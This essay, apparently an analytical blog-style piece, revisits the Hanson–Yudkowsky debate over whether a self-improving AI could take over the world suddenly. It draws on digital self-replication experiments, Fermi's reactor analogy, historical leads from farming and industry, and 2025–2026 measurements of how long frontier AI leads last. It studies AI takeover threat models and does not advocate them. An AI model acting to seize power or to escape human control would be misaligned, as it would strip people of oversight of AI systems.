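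Takeovers were at least as common without random mutations, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. A follow-up from the same Google team overturned this by showing that the first copier can appear without interaction between programs, although it needs interaction to spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that spots a copier when it first appears, before it has spread. Interacting programs produced a copier after about 5 million programs had been tested, while blind sampling took 29 million. But when half the random bytes were instructions, blind sampling needed only 450,000, and a further small change to the mix cut this to 94,000.

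The better mix made a copier about 300 times as likely to appear, a gain of around 8 bits before anything had copied itself. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky concedes about planets and pools, and it suggests that he gave the point too little weight, since the right ingredients can produce much of the gain that he attributed to luck.

We can't use these experiments to estimate how likely life was on Earth, because the programming language had a built-in copy instruction, which chemistry lacked. The results also vary with the language. In one very simple language, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes, and no copier appeared by itself. Even a variant with a 25-byte copier produced none in billions of runs.

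Yudkowsky's account better fits what happens after the first copier appears. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used random 32-byte programs for a real microprocessor, the Z80. The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, survived mutations better, and replaced the first ones. Programs that solved algebra problems got more chances to interact, and the compact copiers had room left to evolve solutions.

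Yudkowsky wondered whether an observer of the first replicator would have expected it to "hit the walls of the tidal pool and stop". Replicators nearly did stop in one version of the Z80 experiment, in which Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that made compact copying easy, along with two similar ones. The programs still developed another compact method when they had problems to solve, but without problems, the clumsy early copiers had not been fully replaced after ten million rounds.

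## Does the origin of life show that AI could take over suddenly?

Yudkowsky never mentions AI in "The First World Takeover", which is partly why Hanson found so little in it to dispute. One reader pointed out that everyone in the debate accepted that AI would be transformative, but they disagreed about whether this would happen soon and suddenly.

Yudkowsky supplied some of the missing argument in a comment on Hanson's next post, "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He thought that nearly all improvements in history had left the process that produced them unchanged. Evolution, for example, still works by mutation, reproduction and selection after it builds a better amoeba. An AI that rewrote itself would be improving the process itself, and the dawn of life was the only event he would compare with that change. He used the comparison only to answer the question "How large an event?", not to extend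 a trend from one event to the other.

An event can be enormous without being sudden, and without one project getting all the gains. Yudkowsky needed separate arguments for both.

### Was the first takeover fast?

The first replicator may have filled its pool quickly. If it doubled once a day, it would have made Yudkowsky's ten billion copies in about 33 days. But better designs took far longer. By the dates Hanson cited in June 2008, 2.7 billion years passed between the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago, and the first sexually reproducing ones, 1.1 billion years ago. The newer date for the last common ancestor of all life would make that gap longer. The first replicator could take over despite improving slowly because it had no rivals. An AI project does have rivals, so it would need to improve much faster than they could respond, and the origin of life is no evidence that it would.

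Yudkowsky also called the first replicator a "Black Swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen by extending earlier trends. A reader addressed as Tyrrell took this to mean that today's models are equally useless for predicting what AI will do. Tyrrell objected that the two situations differ, because Hanson's models already predict a huge transition and even suggest that brain emulation could bring it about. I.J. Good had also described an intelligence explosion decades earlier. If one happens, it won't have been unimaginable in the way squirrels were before life. However, Tyrrell's objection doesn't address who would gain from the transition, which Hanson's models could get wrong even if they are right about the growth.

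In June, Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's view that changes to the process that produces improvements matter most. If that were right, he reasoned, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with inventions such as cells, sex, writing and science. He thought perhaps two of the five most dramatic events in the fossil record fitted the second group and none fitted the first. He also doubted that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking caused industry.

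Natural selection was presumably at work before there were cells to leave fossils, so the missing first event should not count against Yudkowsky. In "Observing Optimization", he replied that the number of organisms is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better while burning 10% more energy, and once it had replaced the old kind, the same supply of prey would support fewer wolves. He would have preferred to measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky's concepts could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped there was some other data to connect them to. The wolf example is sound, but if the record is too unclear to show that changes in the process that improves designs speed up improvement, it cannot give much support to a forecast that the next such change will.

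### The skeptic who had never seen a brain

"Surprised by Brains", from 23 November, is Yudkowsky's most direct use of life as a precedent. In it, two observers who have never met an intelligent being argue about the first humans. Believer expects brains with language to design complex machines within centuries, a thousand times faster than evolution. Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing such machines, and that a hand axe hardly compares with a dividing cell. Believer cites the first replicator as an earlier example of an unprecedented event.

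The joke is that even Believer is far too cautious. Believer's boldest prediction is that after another billion years of evolution, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years.

Skeptic also makes a version of Hanson's argument, saying that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans and so should be about 95% as good at trading ideas. Skeptic adds that comparative advantage should give humans a reason to trade with chimpanzees even if chimpanzees are worse at everything. Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth. This answer is right, and it is the strongest part of the dialogue because it gives a reason why trade might fail to spread the gains.

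As evidence about AI, though, the dialogue is flawed because Yudkowsky already knew how the story ended. Anyone could write a similar conversation about UberTool in which the Believer turns out to be wrong. The dialogue shows that a skeptic can sound sensible and still be badly mistaken, but not how often that happens.

A day later, in "Cascades, Cycles, Insight...", Yudkowsky gave a reason for suddenness that doesn't depend on life. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by piling up layers of graphite and uranium. Let k be the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57, so one more layer of the same material would be enough to let the reaction grow. With 57 layers in place and the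 last control rod far enough out, k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

Yudkowsky invited readers to ask what an AI's k would be, where k is the average number of further improvements of the same size that follow from each improvement the AI makes to itself. If k is 0.9, a single improvement leads to an average total of ten, counting itself, before the process stops. At 0.99, the total is a hundred. If k is above 1, the improvements keep multiplying for as long as k remains above 1.

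It is hard to know how long k would stay there. A reactor can split one uranium atom after another, but Yudkowsky admitted that an AI could not apply the same improvement to the same code twice and would have to find something new each time. Hanson expected the easy improvements to come first and the rest to be very hard, which would push k down as the AI advanced. Yudkowsky could answer that a smarter AI would also be better at finding the hard ones. Thorstad sides with Hanson on this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the leading defenders of rapid self-improvement have not adequately supported the assumptions about growth on which their case rests.

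### Which past events belong together?

Yudkowsky had accused Hanson of relying on surface resemblances between events with different causes. Hanson rejected this characterization in "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He argued that every description of a thing keeps some details and ignores others, and that which details matter depends on the question. You need a hammer's length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil to find out how hard it hits. Its texture and color matter if you want to know whether it will look good on a wall, and for that purpose it might really be similar to a mask.

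Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that somebody still has to choose the details. Hanson had said that how much of a burden a hammer is in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would be very awkward to pack. Anyone who hears this immediately adds shape to the list, because they picture themselves packing the pin. Yudkowsky thought that grouping past events requires the same kind of causal picture, and that to call brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

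Hanson argued that his list was not arbitrary. Yudkowsky's own scenario, he said, involves a mostly self-contained system that grows faster because its knowledge feeds back into its growth more strongly than before. Economists have studied such systems for decades, and thousands of them have tested the concepts Hanson was using.

Yudkowsky's question was a good one, but it applies to his own grouping too. He put the origin of life together with AI because both change how a search works, and that choice already supplies much of his thesis. We can't tell from his grouping or Hanson's whether one project would keep the gains. That also depends on whether anyone else could copy the winner.

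### Why the early winners took nearly everything

Hanson gave his best answer to "The First World Takeover" three days later, in "Emulations Go Foom". He accepted that life had gained a vast lead over nonlife, and humans over other animals, but he attributed both leads mainly to the "enormous difficulty of leaking innovation info across those boundaries". A chimpanzee could not acquire the genes behind a better human brain, so the improvement could spread only as humans spread. By contrast, neighbors could watch and imitate farmers and factory owners, whose leads were much smaller.

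On this account, the first replicator's success is a poor guide to AI, because nothing around it could learn. Leakage did matter among the early replicators, which is why an RNA copier needed its own copies close by. Yudkowsky later made a similar point about the cell boundary. He thought its real purpose was to keep the products of a cell's chemistry inside, rather than to protect the cell from its surroundings. Life's takeover therefore seems to have depended on early replicators keeping their gains, which fits Hanson's view that leakage is what matters.

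Hanson had tried to measure the shrinking leads in *History of Transition Inequality* (June 2008). Early human groups replaced others almost completely, and at times the ancestors of everyone alive now numbered at most a few thousand. When farmers moved into Europe, Africa and Bali, they supplied only about 20–50% of the later population. The rest came from locals who had learned to farm quickly enough to survive. For industry, Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from those Western Europeans. He concluded that starting the industrial revolution had multiplied their share of descendants by less than 2.5.

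The arithmetic for industry is slightly wrong. Going from 18% to 50% multiplies a share by 2.8. Everyone else's share would have fallen from 82% to 50%, so the average Western European of 1500 would have left about 4.6 times as many descendants as the average person elsewhere. Both figures are upper limits, because Hanson treated 50% as the highest likely share.

The farming figure is harder to use because it gives the invaders' final share but not their starting share. If farmers were 1% of the people in a region when they arrived, reaching 20–50% multiplied their share by 20 to 50. That still fits a decline from farming to industry, but it is a large gain. *The day of the farmer* (2011) summarizes the archaeologist Peter Bellwood's view that the first farmers expanded rapidly and "by and large" replaced everyone else. If Bellwood is right, the locals learned much less than Hanson assumed.

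A bigger problem is that descendants may be the wrong thing to count. One reader objected that the inequality to worry about was in power. Hanson agreed that Western Europe had gained more in wealth than in descendants, and in "Emulations Go Foom" he granted that a nation leading in brain emulation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. That would fall well short of Yudkowsky's takeover, but it is not a reassuring upper limit, because Britain acquired an empire even though its neighbors could copy its factories.

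### Could one AI project keep its gains?

Yudkowsky replied that improvements to a mind do not spread the way tools do. Anyone can use Engelbart's mouse, but a person cannot install a better cortex or faster neurons. He argued that even if AIs traded such improvements with each other, humans would be left out.

Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the other AIs. This was the right question, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't answer it. He had given a reason to think AIs might leave humans behind, as humans left chimpanzees behind. But for a single project to take over, something must also keep its AI's discoveries from spreading to other AIs. AIs built in similar ways could share improvements far more easily than species can share genes.

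Secrecy could provide that barrier. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued in June 2008 that farming and industry were too easy to reverse-engineer to stay secret, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a server. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, made a similar point in November. He said companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and armies for much longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathized with communism, but kept its secrets from the Nazis fairly well. Hanson answered that he had never denied that people keep secrets, and had claimed only that human projects leak much more than humans leaked to chimpanzees.

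A few months of secrecy might be enough if progress were fast. Shulman described a project that uses emulated researchers to reduce the hardware each emulation needs. If *h* is the amount of hardware, *e* is the number of researchers each unit of it can run, and *s* is the research done so far, then *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*. Research raises *e*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as often, so a doubling time of one year would become about five weeks. If *e* rises more slowly than *s*, the growth rate falls over time. The same calculation applies to AI researchers that aren't emulations of people.

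Hanson thought Shulman had confused having wealth with having an advantage at getting more. He argued that rivals can invest in research too, and that a project using its own emulations gives up the rent others would have paid, so they are not really cheap. This would be a good reply if the leader wanted to rent out its best researchers, but a leader who expects to gain more by keeping them will do so, and rivals then can't buy equally good ones.

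### Leads and jumps in 2025 and 2026

We now have some evidence about how long an AI developer's lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models whose weights companies keep private. It estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 on Epoch's index of general ability, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November.

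The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber skills in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute found a lag of 4–7 months in August.

The leading companies were closer still to each other. In Epoch's data from late May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 159, 157, 156 and 155, with overlapping margins of error. Companies kept their code on servers, but competitors soon had the same ability anyway. They may have caught up through independent work, hiring, or distillation (training a model on another model's answers), but which one it was hardly matters to the question of a takeover.

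These figures cover only models that Epoch could test. Its data also lists, without a score, an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind. A company that holds back its best model has a longer lead than the index shows, unless its rivals are doing the same.

The lags favor Hanson, but they are measured in months, and a lead of a few months would matter more if the economy grew much faster. One of his reasons for expecting smaller leads assumed that a lead lasts for a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, four months is about 2% of a doubling and brings growth of about 1.6%. In an economy that doubles every month, as Hanson thought possible, four months brings 16-fold growth. To keep a lead down to 2% of a doubling, rivals would then have to catch up in about 16 hours. Some kinds of copying might speed up that much, especially if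 AIs did it, but hiring people and building data centers probably would not.

Much therefore depends on how gradually growth speeds up. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, each much less time than the economy had previously taken to double. In 2008 he expected the next switch to take a few years at most. In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition lasting roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries. A decade would give rivals much more time to adapt than a few years would, and far more than if an AI in a basement took over within weeks.

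Progress in released models has also been fairly smooth. On Epoch AI's index, the scores of OpenAI's main models rose from 150 in August 2025 to 158 in April 2026, and no single release added more than about four points. Particular skills can improve faster. For example, scores on a test of understanding furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

This is evidence that no jump has happened yet, but weaker evidence that none is coming. On the morning of Fermi's experiment, the team pulled the control rod out a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and then leveled off. That afternoon, Fermi had the rod moved another twelve inches. He knew the radiation would not level off this time because he had measured the pile and done the calculation, which nobody has been able to do for AI.
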